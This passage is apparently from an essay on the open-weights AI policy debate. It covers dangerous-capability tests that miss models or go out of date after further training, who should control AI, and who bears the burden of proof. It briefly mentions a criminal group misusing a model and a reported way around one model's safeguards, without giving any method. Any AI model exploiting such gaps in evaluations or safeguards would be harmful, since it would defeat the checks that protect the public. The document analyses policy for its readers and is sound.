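Tests can also miss dangerous models. Suppose each dangerous model independently has a 10% chance of passing, and ten developers each submit one. The chance that at least one passes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If someone later discovers the mistake, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not weights that others have already downloaded.

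A correct test result can also go out of date. GLM-5.3's gains came from training GLM-5.2's base model further, so a test of GLM-5.2 would have underestimated what a well-funded group could make from it. Evaluators can try this kind of training themselves, as Tse and colleagues recommend, but it makes the tests slower and more expensive.

Tests of this kind would still provide evidence sooner than waiting for real victims. They could also show either side to be wrong, if the rule stated in advance which results would loosen it. People who favour open weights have little reason to accept a threshold that regulators can only lower.

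### Who should hold power

Even if everyone shared the same forecast, they would still disagree about some questions, most importantly who should be able to control AI.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) thinks the argument about safety is partly about money. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the open-weights letter. According to Mozilla's figures, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian also argues that a company's ability to cut off access affects only its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears "were never customers".

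CyberCartel is a counterexample, since it used Claude until Anthropic revoked the credential. But Krikorian's complaint would apply even if revoking access always stopped criminals, because someone would still have to decide whose access to revoke.

Anthropic's models were suspended in June. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The Stimson Center argues that access restrictions deserve more scrutiny if officials can use safety measures as political leverage over companies.

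Forecasters can inform this choice by estimating how often a government would abuse the power to switch off models and how many attacks that power would prevent. But two people who accept both estimates can still disagree about how much independence to give up for safety, just as they can about police powers. *Why They Disagree* found few moral disputes of this kind, but its three topics didn't include who should control AI.

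### Who bears the burden of proof

The other lasting disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. If that is true by definition, no evidence could count against it. The claim also doesn't specify how much more risk they carry, which is what matters for policy.

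The opposite presumption has a better factual basis. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for "a strong prior favoring open source" because open source has long helped technology advance. But its author also expects attack to far outpace defence in the long term, since human bodies are vulnerable and hard to upgrade. The record with ordinary software may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of releasing models that can help design weapons.

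Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had a similar argument. One wrote that people who fear a catastrophe naturally have to prove more, because they are predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both put the burden of proof on those who are worried. For new drugs, the burden is on the maker, who has to show that a drug is safe before anyone can buy it.

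A simplified calculation shows how much this choice matters. Delaying a release makes sense if

chance of disaster > cost of delay / cost of disaster

Suppose a delay would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if publishing the model raises the chance of a disaster by more than one percentage point. Suppose also that the evidence shows only that the increase is between 0.5 and 5 points. If supporters of limits have to prove that it is above one point, they can't, and the developer may publish. If the developer has to prove that it is below one point, it can't do so either, and has to wait. The decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, though better tests could narrow the range until it lies entirely above or below one point.
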